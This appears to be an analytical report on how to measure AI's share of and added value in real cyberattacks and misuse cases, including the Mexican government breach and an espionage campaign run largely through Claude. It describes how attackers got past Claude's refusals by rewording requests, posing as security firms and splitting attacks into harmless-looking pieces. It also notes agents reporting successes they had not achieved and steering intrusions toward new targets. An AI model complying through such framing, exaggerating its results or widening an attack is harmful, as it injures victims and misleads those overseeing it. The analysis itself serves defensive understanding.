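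Other critics thought there was little new in the attack, which used familiar tools, as Anthropic itself wrote. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called it a "marketing stunt". He also complained that most organisations can't patch the servers they know about or keep their staff from choosing bad passwords, so attackers wreck them with simple scripts anyway. Card's argument is about uplift. If he is right, Claude may have made little difference to who got hacked, but it could still have done nearly all the work, because a model can run old tools against badly defended networks as easily as a person can.

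The accusation of marketing is about Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, went further and accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to scare people into regulating open-source models out of existence. Meta had released such models itself, so it also had a stake in the argument. Neither company's interests show whether the percentage is right.

Only Tentler's other objection directly disputes the reported share. He doubted that the attackers had got models to do what nobody else could, and asked why Claude would give them what they wanted 90 percent of the time when everyone else got refusals and nonsense. If models refuse and make mistakes that often, they could not have done most of a real intrusion.

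The argument was reasonable in November 2025, but it conflates doing 90 percent of the work with granting 90 percent of the requests. A model can refuse half of someone's requests and still do nearly all the work if the person keeps rewording them. GTG-1002's operators also falsely told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and they split the attack into pieces that looked harmless individually.

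Claude both refused and complied during the Mexican breach, which began about three months after Anthropic detected the spying. According to Gambit's director of threat intelligence, quoted in Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*, Claude resisted certain requests throughout, questioning whether the work was legitimate and asking for proof of authorisation. Yet the attacker needed only about 40 minutes to get from Claude's first refusal to running code on a government server.

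Attackers have since needed even less skill and involvement. In June, *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a beginner had breached 14 companies with Claude and OpenAI's coding agent. In September, *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026) described an operator whose AI agents ran almost the entire attack by themselves and compromised at least 27 companies in six days.

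The later cases refute the claim that models could not or would not do most of an intrusion. They remove the main reason to think Claude couldn't have done 80 to 90 percent of the work in September 2025, but they don't prove that it did, partly because models improved in between.

### The breach of the Mexican government

Gambit's researchers were testing new ways to watch what hackers do online when they found the Mexican material, which included long conversations with Claude. They announced the breach in February 2026 and published a technical report, *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*, in April.

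The intrusions ran from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026. SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), a security company's summary of the technical report, lists nine government organisations as victims and reports the theft of 195 million taxpayer records from the federal tax authority and about 220 million civil records from Mexico City's registry. The attacker used Claude Code for the break-ins. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 analysed information from 305 of the tax authority's servers and wrote 2,597 reports on what the attacker had found.

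Gambit's headline figure is that Claude Code generated about 75 percent of the commands that the attacker ran remotely on the victims' computers. According to the passage of the report quoted in Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions*, the recovered files also contained 1,088 prompts from the attacker, which led to 5,317 commands by the AI over 34 sessions, or about five commands per prompt.

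Gambit's figure has an advantage over Anthropic's because its unit is clear. It also allows some arithmetic. If the 5,317 commands are the 75 percent, there were about 7,090 remote commands in all, and some 1,770 of them did not come from Claude. An analyst could also count each prompt and each command as one action. The attacker then took 1,088 actions and Claude took 5,317, or 83 percent of the total.

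That would put the Mexican breach inside Anthropic's range for the spying campaign, so the AI shares barely reflect how differently the people in the two cases seem to have behaved. The Mexican attacker sent an average of about 120 prompts for each organisation on Gambit's list, while GTG-1002's operators faced perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. The comparison is rough, since many prompts involve no real decision and Anthropic did not publish how many messages the operators typed. Still, the Mexican attacker seems to have worked alongside Claude, while GTG-1002's operators mostly checked in on it.

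Even the number of prompts may be unreliable, because one copy of a model can write instructions to another, and in agent logs these can be indistinguishable from messages a person typed. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) raises this problem for the logs of seven of METR's technical staff. A spot check of 100 messages from the most advanced user found no obvious mistakes, so the problem may be small in these logs. It could be much larger in the logs of an attacker with a more automated set-up.

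### What a count of commands leaves out

The attacker started preparing in November 2025, about a month before the first major intrusions, and had written prompts and a list of pre-approved commands by the time the attack began. The 75 percent figure doesn't include this preparation. The ratio of five commands per prompt also partly reflects the attacker's settings, because an agent with more pre-approved commands can do more before it has to stop and ask.

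The 75 percent figure also omits GPT-4.1's work, because none of it involved running a command on a victim's computer. GPT-4.1 read information from 305 servers and wrote 2,597 reports, which would have taken a team of analysts a long time. Measured by the hours people would have needed, the two models together may have done well over 75 percent of the work.

Writing software also adds nothing to the share, although the attack depended on it. Gambit recovered more than 400 attack scripts. Dragos, an industrial security firm, helped Gambit with the part of the case that involved a water utility in Monterrey. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes a program of about 17,000 lines and 49 modules that Claude wrote in full and kept improving during the intrusion. Starting that program counts as one command, the same as listing the files in a folder.

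Failed attempts, by contrast, count in full. At one point Claude revised an attack script eight times in seven minutes, and every version it ran would have added to its total.

The water utility case also shows that the number of commands is a poor measure of their importance. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server that connected it to the industrial side. The attacker had shown no interest in industrial systems and no real knowledge of them. Claude recognised what the server was and judged it a valuable target, which changed the direction of the intrusion and may have taken only a few commands. Claude then made a large automated attempt to log in, which failed, and Dragos found no sign that the attacker reached the industrial equipment. That failed attempt could count as one command or thousands, depending on how an analyst treats automated guesses.

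### Denials, and a funding announcement

Some of the alleged victims denied a breach. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no unauthorised access in recent months, and the state of Jalisco said only federal networks had been affected. Rankiteo's *Monterrey Water Utility and Civil Registry of Mexico* says the tax authority also denied a breach, but Claims Journal reported only that the tax authority had not immediately commented.

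Gambit's findings are hard to reconcile with this. They include 13,800 voter card records taken from the electoral institute and 37 database servers in Jalisco under the attacker's control. An organisation that failed to notice an intrusion could deny it in good faith, and government agencies have reasons to play one down. But an attacker's logs aren't completely reliable either, because an AI can report successes it has not had, as Claude sometimes did when GTG-1002 used it. By September 2026 Gambit was addressing this problem explicitly. In his account of the attacks on online retailers, Sela distinguishes what the AI only claimed from stolen data found on the attacker's server and break-ins that Gambit verified itself.

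Even if the denials are true, the 75 percent figure could still be right, because it measures the share of commands Claude sent, whether or not they achieved anything. But the breach would then be much weaker evidence of what AI allowed a person to do.

Accounts of the case also differ on basic facts. In March, *Claude code abused to steal 150GB in cyberattack on Mexican agencies* (Paganini, 2026) gave the victims as ten government agencies and a financial institution. The April report gives nine organisations, and Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* gives eleven plus the water utility. Live Science describes a small group of hackers, whereas SOCRadar and Hackread describe one person. The disagreement over the number of attackers matters most for judging the AI's role, because the claim that AI let one operator do the work of a team depends on there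 having been one operator.

Gambit also had something to sell, and it published its first account of the breach alongside the announcement of its public launch with 61 million dollars from investors.

The Mexican case has more outside support than Anthropic's. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved, which confirms that somebody was misusing Claude, though not what they stole. The technical report includes indicators of compromise. Dragos examined more than 350 of the recovered files and concluded that the AI had used well-known techniques quickly and had invented nothing. However, Dragos read the same files as Gambit, so incomplete or misleading files would have misled both firms.

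### Telemetry and recovered files

A great strength of a provider's telemetry is that the attacker can't delete or edit it. It records every request made through the accounts the provider has identified, when each was made, and whether the model refused. The provider can also read it during an attack, as Anthropic did in September 2025, and shut the accounts down.

In the Mexican case, though, Anthropic's telemetry would have covered only the break-ins and OpenAI's only the analysis, so neither company alone could have worked out the AI's share of the whole operation. The attacker's files covered both. They also appear to contradict OpenAI's statement in February that the hacker had tried to misuse its models and that they had refused, because Gambit recovered 2,597 reports that it attributes to GPT-4.1. OpenAI may have been referring to different requests. Its systems may also not have recognised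 the analysis as part of an attack, since administrators routinely summarise how a server is set up.

Recovered files can be nearly as detailed as telemetry, depending on what the attacker kept. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes more than 1,000 sessions from one attacker's machine, including the prompts, the tools used, the models' reasoning and the recorded policy violations. There were so many sessions that the investigators had Claude build a program to help sort through them.

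Without the conversations, investigators have to guess how much the AI did. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied two campaigns in Latin America in 2026 and inferred the use of language models from long runs of numbered scripts, each fixing the last, and from file names such as "exploit_creative". The inference is plausible, and one of the groups was also running a chat program for language models on its server. But people number their failed scripts too, and a list of file names isn't enough to work out what percentage of an attack a model carried out.

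Recovered files also come disproportionately from careless attackers. Unit 42 regards leaving such files open to the internet as a sign of inexperience, and suggests that mistakes like this are the most reliable way to track less skilled attackers who use AI. A well-resourced spying group is much less likely to leave its server open. Less skilled attackers may rely on AI more than professionals do, so an average of the shares found in recovered files would probably be too high for attackers in general. Telemetry is biased instead towards people whose misuse was conspicuous enough for the provider to notice.

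Recovered files are much easier for outsiders to check than a provider's logs. Gambit could give the Mexican files to Dragos. When it later found 28 chat sessions between Russian-speaking criminals and the AI agent in Cursor, a programming tool, Reuters reviewed data from the case, according to eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says*. A provider has better reasons to keep its logs private, because they can contain victims' stolen data and instructions that other attackers could copy. Totals would reveal neither, so Anthropic could have published how many requests GTG-1002 made, how many messages the operators seem to have typed and how it calculated 80 to 90 percent from those numbers, without helping anyone repeat the attack.

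The strongest evidence would combine session files recovered from a server with the model provider's own records. An attacker can plant or alter files, but the provider could catch this by checking them against its records, and the files could fill gaps in those records. This only works when attackers use a model that a company hosts. If they run a downloaded model on their own computers, no provider has any telemetry, and investigators depend on the attacker having been careless enough to leave evidence.

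## Catalogues of many incidents

Investigators rarely recover anything as detailed as the Mexican attacker's session logs, so most published accounts of attacks don't contain enough information to calculate an AI share. People who compile these accounts usually sort the attacks into a few levels of AI involvement instead. This takes much less evidence than calculating a percentage, and it lets them compare one year with another. But the results depend on how they define the levels and which attacks they hear about.

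### 289 reported attacks

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is an online catalogue of cyberattacks since 2023 in which attackers used AI or are credibly suspected of using it. The security writer Daniel Miessler built it over a few weeks to find out how much attackers really use AI (*Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using*, 2026).

By 17 November 2026 the catalogue contained 289 attacks. The AI ran on its own in 25 of them, was semi-autonomous in 67 and assisted a human in 197. Miessler also counts 92 attacks in which AI "did attack work". This seems to mean the 25 and the 67 together, since they also total 92.

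| Year | Reported attacks | AI did attack work | Percentage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The cases counted as assistance include cloning a chief executive's voice, researching targets with ChatGPT and using it to write malware. The line between assistance and attack work seems to depend on whether the AI itself acted against the victim, not on how much it contributed. The line between "semi-autonomous" and "on its own" presumably depends on how often people stepped in during the attack, which is missing from many published accounts.

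Like a task share, these degrees don't measure uplift. In one of the assisted cases, from March 2025, a novice was building malware and may have needed the AI far more than an expert who lets an agent run a whole attack.

Each case also has an evidence grade. In the 146 "confirmed" cases, the AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI and has evidence such as telemetry or recovered prompts. In another 110, graded "strong", a credible firm or agency inferred that attackers used AI from traces such as comments in the code. The remaining 33 are "suspected" because the evidence is thin or second-hand. The grades cover whether attackers used AI at all, so a case can be confirmed even if only the attackers know how much of the attack the AI ran.

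Of the 289 cases, 57 have two or more independent publishers, 201 have one, and 31 come only from incident databases. Readers therefore depend on a single organisation's account for most of the catalogue. Even when a case has two publishers, they may have worked from the same evidence, as Gambit and Dragos did in the Mexican case.

The totals also depend on what counts as one attack. Five of the 27 cases from 2024 are hacking groups that OpenAI and Microsoft named together that February for using ChatGPT. Counting announcements rather than groups would have made them one case.

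Some catalogues also judge cause. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts press reports about AI. Its entry *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025) classes GTG-1002's spying campaign as an AI incident on the grounds that Claude automated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical tasks, "thus its development and use directly led to the harm". If this means that the breaches would not have happened without Claude, it doesn't follow, because Claude's share of the tasks doesn't show what would have happened without it.

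### Scales of autonomy

A label like "on its own" needs a definition, and one definition used for hacking is borrowed from self-driving cars. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) argues that the security industry confuses automation with autonomy. An automated system carries out predefined tasks without a person, while an autonomous one adapts to situations its designers didn't program it to handle. The paper proposes six levels, based on how many of four jobs the AI does: planning, scanning for weaknesses, exploiting them, and working out how to fix them.

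| Level | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0. No tools | Nothing | Everything, without even a text editor |
| 1. Manual tools | Nothing | Make every decision and use ordinary tools |
| 2. AI-assisted | Helps to plan | Carry out every action |
| 3. Semi-automated | Plans, scans and exploits | Check results, handle unusual cases and choose fixes |
| 4. Cybersecurity AI | Plans, scans, exploits and mitigates | Oversee it |
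| 5. Autonomous | All four, in all conditions | Nothing |

A system that has to wait for a human click can't get past Level 3, however long it runs between clicks. Mayoral-Vilches had marketing claims in mind, such as those for XBOW, an AI that looks for security flaws. Its makers called it "fully autonomous", but their own staff reviewed its findings before submitting them. Mayoral-Vilches also has his own product to promote, since his only example of Level 4 is a system he helped build.

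GTG-1002's campaign fits Level 3 because Claude planned, scanned and broke in but had to wait for the operators' approval between phases. Unlike the figure of 80 to 90 percent, this classification shows that people could have stopped the attack at several points.

The scale works less well for an attack without such approvals. In November 2026 Google announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from end to end. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the hackers' system developed attacks on widely used software and launched them with no human in the loop at any stage. It didn't fix the flaws it found, since attackers have little reason to. Level 4 requires mitigation, so the attack gets the same level as GTG-1002's campaign, where people approved every phase. Mayoral-Vilches designed the scale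 for people who test systems in order to secure them, and anyone who applies it to criminals should probably drop mitigation, the fourth job.

*COAST*, another six-level scale, from the Dutch security firm Securify, avoids this problem. Its levels depend on who decides what to do next and what triggers human involvement. In GTG-1002's campaign, the end of a phase triggered human involvement, and in Google's case nothing did, so the scale can distinguish the two. Securify also grades how well a highly autonomous system records its reasoning, because unlogged reasoning is lost.

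Google's "first" seems inconsistent with the 25 attacks that Miessler lists as having run on their own. eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools* reports that, as recently as September, Google had not seen an attack that was fully autonomous from start to finish. Google may not know of some of the 25, or may doubt the accounts. More likely, it uses a stricter definition that requires the AI to do everything from finding the flaw to breaking in, while Miessler may accept an attack in which a person chose the target and the AI did the rest.

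### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic can see what attackers asked Claude to do, so it can classify them in more detail than an outsider can. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They chose accounts whose activity they knew well enough to match to MITRE ATT&CK, which divides its 14 tactics into hundreds of techniques. Most of the attackers wanted help with preparation. Of the accounts, 560 used Claude to help develop malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one part of a victim's network to another.

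Among these accounts, using a wide range of techniques was a poor sign of a dangerous attacker, although security teams have traditionally treated it as one. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026). GTG-1002 scored the maximum of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale but used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of attackers rated medium-risk and fewer than several rated low-risk.

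That scale, the AI Risk Enablement Score, adds together three components: how threatening the attacker is, how much the model contributed to the harm the attacker asked for, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they wanted to flag cases such as one where an attacker has built working malware with Claude but has no known victim yet. They acknowledge that, as a result, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

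Adding the components also makes the score a poor measure of uplift, although Guru and colleagues sometimes treat it as one. Suppose each component can contribute up to about a third of the total. An expert spy might get 30 points for threat, 5 for the model's contribution and 15 for impact, and a novice might get 5, 30 and 15. Both score 50, even though Claude contributed far more to the novice's project. The points for the model's contribution are a judgement about what Claude did, and there is no comparison group to show what the attacker would have managed without it.

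The number of techniques failed as a measure partly because a model can supply techniques that its user doesn't understand, so a long list no longer takes much skill. A count also gives a phishing email the same weight as lateral movement, although the accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. GTG-1002 stood out because its software let Claude carry out one technique after another with little human input. ATT&CK has no entry for that kind of coordination, so the coordination added nothing to the group's total of 30 techniques.

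Across all 832 accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so the number of techniques explains only about 7 percent of the variation in scores. This shows that the two measures differ, but not that the score is right. Guru and colleagues describe lateral movement as one of the activities with the most weight in their scoring, so accounts that include it probably score high partly because of how the score is calculated. They also published the score seven months after Anthropic had publicised GTG-1002's campaign, and they would presumably have reconsidered a formula that ranked it low. A fairer test would be whether scores assigned early in an investigation predict how much damage the attackers later do.

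The study also found a trend like the one in Miessler's catalogue. The share of accounts rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second. Attackers used Claude more for work inside networks and less for phishing. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

### The 84 percent headline

In October 2026, CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) publicised a survey from Semperis, a company that sells protection for the systems that control who can log in to a network. The survey was about ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock up or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees’ homes and families*, it sampled 1,200 IT and security professionals, all at organisations that had suffered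 at least one successful ransomware attack.

The headline gives 84 percent as a share of attacks, but the article's opening sentence gives it as a share of surveyed victims. The confusion began with Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report* (2026), whose summary also refers to attacks. The difference could be large, because 69 percent of the organisations had suffered several successful attacks within a year. Suppose 100 victims had four attacks each, and 84 of them noticed AI in only one. AI would then have played a part in 84 of the 400 attacks, or 21 percent.

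An attack counted if it had "weaponized AI in some way", so a phishing email polished by a chatbot would presumably qualify. The figure may also include attacks in which the criminals used no AI. Semperis reports that 40 percent of respondents were victims of an "AI-based" attack and that 44 percent of victims said attackers had exploited the victims' own AI systems. These percentages add up to the overall figure of 84, which may be a coincidence. If it isn't, fewer than half of the victims reported that the attackers used AI, and the rest reported attacks on an AI, which a person could have carried out without using AI.

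It is also unclear how the victims knew that AI was involved. Unit 42 had to infer that language models were involved, even with files from attackers' servers. A victim often has only the malware, the ransom note and whatever logs survived.

Even if every answer was correct and the 84 percent really is a share of attacks, it gives almost no information about the AI share. The average AI share across all attacks would be under 1 percent if AI did 1 percent of the work in each attack counted in the 84 percent, and 84 percent if it did all the work in them.

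The survey can't show how many attacks AI caused, either. To calculate an attributable fraction, Semperis would have needed to compare success rates with and without AI, but it surveyed only organisations where attackers had succeeded. AI may have been essential to most of those attacks, or the attackers may have got in with an AI-written email when one they wrote themselves would have worked as well.

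Another security company, Proofpoint (2026), came closer to asking about uplift when it surveyed 953 security professionals in March and April 2026. Of the organisations affected by ransomware, 65 percent said that AI had made the attacks more effective. But to answer, respondents had to guess how effective the same attacks would have been without AI.

Investigators who examine attacks directly apply a stricter standard. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* (November 2026) describes a ransomware attack carried out partly by a human at a keyboard and partly by an AI agent. It was the first such case investigated by Baciu's employer, the security firm Bitdefender. This is compatible with the survey, because Semperis would count an attack that used an AI-polished email, but Bitdefender would not call that attack a "hybrid". The label "linked to AI" may soon apply to every attack, and it would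 then no longer help to tell attacks apart. Google's researchers already assume that all attackers use AI in some capacity, as the headline of ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* suggests.

### Which attacks get counted

The survey suggests how much a catalogue of published reports can miss. If 84 percent of Semperis' respondents are right, about 1,000 organisations in a single survey had suffered a ransomware attack linked to AI. That is more than three times the number of attacks of all kinds that Miessler found worldwide for a period of almost four years. Many of the respondents may be wrong about the AI, but most victims never publish an account of the attack. Miessler's site carries a warning that its counts show what people noticed and wrote up, "which is not the same as what happened".

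The missing cases probably differ from the published ones, because some uses of AI are much easier to notice than others. Otto reports that the tools in Google's case traded stealth for speed and left noisy traces, but a well-written phishing email shows almost no sign that a model wrote it. Catalogues therefore probably overrepresent attacks that AI ran and underrepresent those it only assisted.

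Limited telemetry distorts Anthropic's study in a different way. Someone who wrote malware with Claude and then used a rival model inside the victim's network would look like a low-risk user who never got past preparation. Google can partly avoid this problem because it also investigates break-ins. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers other companies' tools as well as Google's own model, Gemini.

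Growing interest in the subject also leads to more reports, which could account for much of the increase in Miessler's total from 80 cases in 2025 to 177 in 2026. It less easily explains why attack work rose from 16 to 45 percent of the cases, because a general increase in reporting would add cases of both kinds. The ratio of attack work to assistance roughly quadrupled, from 13 cases against 67 in 2025 to 79 against 98 in 2026. For changes in reporting alone to explain this, publishers would have had to become about four times as likely to report a case of attack work, relative to a case of assistance.

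Some shift of that sort is plausible. Chatbot-written emails no longer make news as they did in 2023, while security firms compete to announce the first attack of each new kind. Miessler also filled in the earlier years in late 2026, using reports that may have left out how much the AI did by itself. But these changes in reporting seem unlikely to explain all of a fourfold shift. Firms still report assisted attacks, which also rose, and models have become much better at running attacks. The tools for this are also spreading. Miessler's companion index lists 154 free programs that let AI agents carry out attacks, and 14 of them have turned up in real operations by 26 groups.

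Counting all attacks of a given kind, whether or not AI played a part, avoids relying on anyone's ability to spot AI. Otto reports that Google counted 22 zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. AI may well have caused much of that increase, but the count can't separate its effect from that of more attackers, buggier software or more diligent counting.

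## Judging after the fact what the AI added

To find out how much AI added to an attack, an investigator has to estimate how the same people would have done without it, and nobody can rerun the attack to check. Anthropic made several such estimates in the September 2026 report that describes the hacktivist with 42 targets. Anthropic judges this uplift by speed, scale and depth. The report doesn't define these terms, but in its cases speed is mostly how quickly attackers finish and scale is how many victims they reach. Depth seems to mean either how far they get into a victim's systems or how much expertise they can draw on.

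Judging what the AI added requires a comparison with what would have happened without it. One criminal in the report went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. That counts as uplift only if the same criminal would have taken longer, or failed, without Claude.

### Substitutes for a control group

An investigator can start with what the actor achieved before it had AI. In one such comparison, Anthropic says that a Chinese intelligence unit that monitors religious groups once had many teams of analysts and is now a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. If so, the AI saved a lot of labour. But Anthropic doesn't say how many analysts there were, how much they produced or where they went. Its case study of what appears to be the same operation describes only one operator doing what Anthropic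 judges to be a team's work.

A better record exists for Midnight Blizzard, a Russian espionage group that broke into US government departments in 2020 by tampering with software from the company SolarWinds. Language models were little use to hackers then, so the group's old campaigns could serve as a baseline. Anthropic links the group to an operation in which AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and rebuilt it until it went undetected. An investigator could compare how long the group took to replace detected malware before and after it had AI, but Anthropic gives neither time. Any difference could also reflect other changes since 2020, such as a bigger budget after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

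Comparing the attackers with similar people who don't use AI avoids that problem, but it is hard to tell who is similar. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) attributes an automated search for software flaws to "two Chinese undergraduates". According to Anthropic, one of them had interned at a security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, which is more experience than that description suggests. For less skilled attackers, the participants without AI in a randomised trial could provide a rough baseline. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes one such trial with 157 participants.

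An expert can also look at what the attackers produced and estimate how much human labour it would have taken. This method needs no comparison group, but people would not necessarily have done all the work that an AI did. For example, Claude wrote a proposal of more than 200 pages for a Chinese anti-torpedo system. A human team might have written 40 pages and won the same approval.

The estimate also depends on whether it considers what the AI's user, or the organisation behind that user, could have done without the AI. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking operative who spoke no Arabic and used Claude to try to recruit informants in Syria in the local dialect. Claude gave the operative an ability they lacked. Anthropic tentatively suspects that a state security service commissioned the work, and Claude may only have saved that service the cost of hiring an Arabic speaker.

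Finally, an investigator can look at what happened when the AI stopped helping. This comes closest to an experiment, because the same person loses the AI's help partway through. When a pro-Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic asked Claude to name real people as militants, Claude refused, and the operator settled for claims from anonymous sources.

Often, though, the attacker switches to another model. The hacker who breached the Mexican government turned to ChatGPT when Claude ran into problems, according to Claims Journal. Anthropic found a platform for virologists that sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the platform's accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Cases like these are evidence about Claude's marginal risk because they show how easily people can replace it, but they don't show what the same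 people would have done without any AI.

### Work that once needed many skilled operators

Anthropic's main claim about hacking is that AI has removed the gap in labour and tools between state-backed groups and individuals. Anthropic cites the hacktivist, several financially motivated criminals and the Russian espionage operation, which each ran a campaign against many victims. Anthropic writes that "a year ago" such campaigns would have taken "many skilled operators" with specialist knowledge.

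The only comparison behind this is an estimate of the labour replaced, and Anthropic doesn't show how it made the estimate. It gives no number of operators or hours, and it doesn't describe any similar campaign that people ran without AI.

The baseline is also unclear. If "a year ago" means the world with the models of that time, the claim is about one year of progress in AI. If it means a world without AI, as Anthropic's definition of uplift requires, the date is wrong, because GTG-1002 was already using Claude to attack about thirty organisations in September 2025, a year before the report.

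The hacktivist is probably the best evidence for the claim, because few people are good at so many different kinds of work. This person broke into websites through a previously undocumented flaw, intercepted passwords, and built a search engine that combined tens of millions of stolen records so that anyone could look up members of a political movement by name. But Anthropic doesn't describe what the hacktivist could do before using Claude, so the person may already have been unusually skilled.

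The number of victims is weaker evidence, because attacking a second victim with the same method usually takes much less work than attacking the first. The hacktivist used the same flaw against at least four websites. Another group found one way into an AI company and tried it on about thirty in four days. A criminal who breached one software supplier got data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. Multiplying the work of one break-in by the number of victims would greatly exaggerate the labour that AI replaced.

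The Russian operation doesn't fit the claim well. Anthropic refers to "one of the operators", so there were others, and a state espionage service has skilled staff. Claude may have let it use fewer of them, but nobody outside the service knows how many it used.

Anthropic also writes that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique, and that the economics had changed instead. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) sums this up as "cheaper attacks, not new ones". That seems right for an organisation that could have hired people, but less clearly so for someone working alone, who may not have been able to afford the attack before.

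### Autonomy and harm

Anthropic warns that "autonomy and harm are separate axes". Its evidence is that several of the most serious compromises in the report came from operations in which a human directed every step. It doesn't name these compromises or explain how it ranked seriousness, but its cases support the point fairly well.

The undergraduates' group had thirteen AI agents that collected material on a schedule without human involvement, much of it already public, such as US military contract notices. The Russian operation took more than 300,000 national identity records from one North African government agency, along with email from at least eight organisations. A human made each targeting decision in that operation, but some scheduled jobs copied victims' files without anyone's involvement, so a single label for the whole operation's autonomy would be misleading.

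A consultant in Mali used Claude to design and write a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards for the state intelligence service. The finished platform runs on other models, on the service's own computers, so Claude did none of the surveillance itself, although it did much of the engineering. The platform kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant.

Autonomy can still increase the total harm. Anthropic argues that autonomy reduces the effort each attack takes without changing the potential gain, so targets that weren't worth the trouble become worth attacking. If that is right, a high AI share is a sign that more attacks are coming, but not that any one of them will be severe.

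### Reach, readiness and clerical help

Speed, scale and depth suit hacking, and Anthropic uses different measures in other fields. It rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which has six categories. Category One is content that stays within one community on one platform, and higher categories mean wider exposure. The ratings have little to do with how much content the operations produced.

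| Influence operation | Reported output | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Posts praising a Kenyan minister | Batches of 50 posts | One |
| About 70 fake news sites, traced to a French agency | At least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages | Two |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | At least 1,500 headlines and 300 stories | Three |
| Pro-Russian propaganda in the Central African Republic | Daily radio content | Four |

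The operation in the Central African Republic got the highest rating because it had a radio station, which the Russian mercenary company Wagner set up in 2017. The station could have reached the same listeners with scripts that people wrote, so the rating is almost useless for judging uplift. A low rating doesn't prove low uplift either, because Anthropic shut down some operations before they could find an audience.

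Anthropic rates weapons software by technology readiness level, a scale NASA devised for space technology that runs from 1 (a basic principle) to 9 (a system proven in use). Anthropic applied it to a Russian team's project for a swarm of armed drones, which had got as far as simulations and loading code onto real circuit boards. The level describes how close a weapon is to working, regardless of who developed it. To measure uplift, Anthropic would also have to estimate the level the team would have reached without Claude. In all four of its weapons-development cases, the people involved already had relevant expertise and access to hardware.

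One of these cases was a group in Yemen that used Claude in place of software engineers and test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group was asking Claude why. This shows that the group relied on Claude, but they might have reached a failed test without Claude's help.

In biology, Anthropic gives its judgement in words. A researcher working on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and Anthropic estimated that the uplift was "primarily clerical assistance in data analysis, study ideation and design". Designing a study isn't usually clerical work, so Anthropic presumably means that Claude added little to what the researcher already knew.

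Part of the reasoning is that Anthropic's safeguards had limited this researcher to two older models, which the company says can't do expert-level biology. That is sensible, but it makes the estimate depend partly on tests of the models and not only on what happened in this case. Anthropic adds that a more capable model would have given substantially more uplift, which compares Claude with better AI instead of with no AI.

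In another case, a newer model, Opus 5, drafted an entire grant application for virus research in about an hour, which must have saved the applicant a lot of time. But Anthropic doesn't assert that any of the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. The Next Web reports that Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said of a similar case that the company didn't know whether the research was meant for a weapon. Without knowing that, nobody can quantify uplift defined as extra harm.

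### Three AI personas to one real person

People can still have a lot to do when an AI does a large share of the work, as the case of a Chinese app studio in Anthropic's report shows. The studio advertised its more than 20 dating apps as fully human, but Claude ran about three quarters of the profiles as personas. The rest belonged to real people whom the studio paid. Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude sent roughly 2.36 million messages, and its personas talked to at least 25,000 people.

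The paid workers made live video calls and followed users on social media to convince them that the apps were genuine. Claude couldn't do either. It accounted for 75 percent of the profiles, probably a larger share of the messages, and none of the live video calls. Even the workers' own messages are hard to classify, because another AI model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one.

The number of messages gives a rough estimate of the labour replaced. Claude sent about 169,000 a day. Someone who sent a message every 30 seconds for eight hours would send 960, so matching Claude would have taken about 176 people working every day. But without Claude, the studio might have run a smaller fraud or given the conversations to one of the other models it was already using, instead of hiring 176 people.

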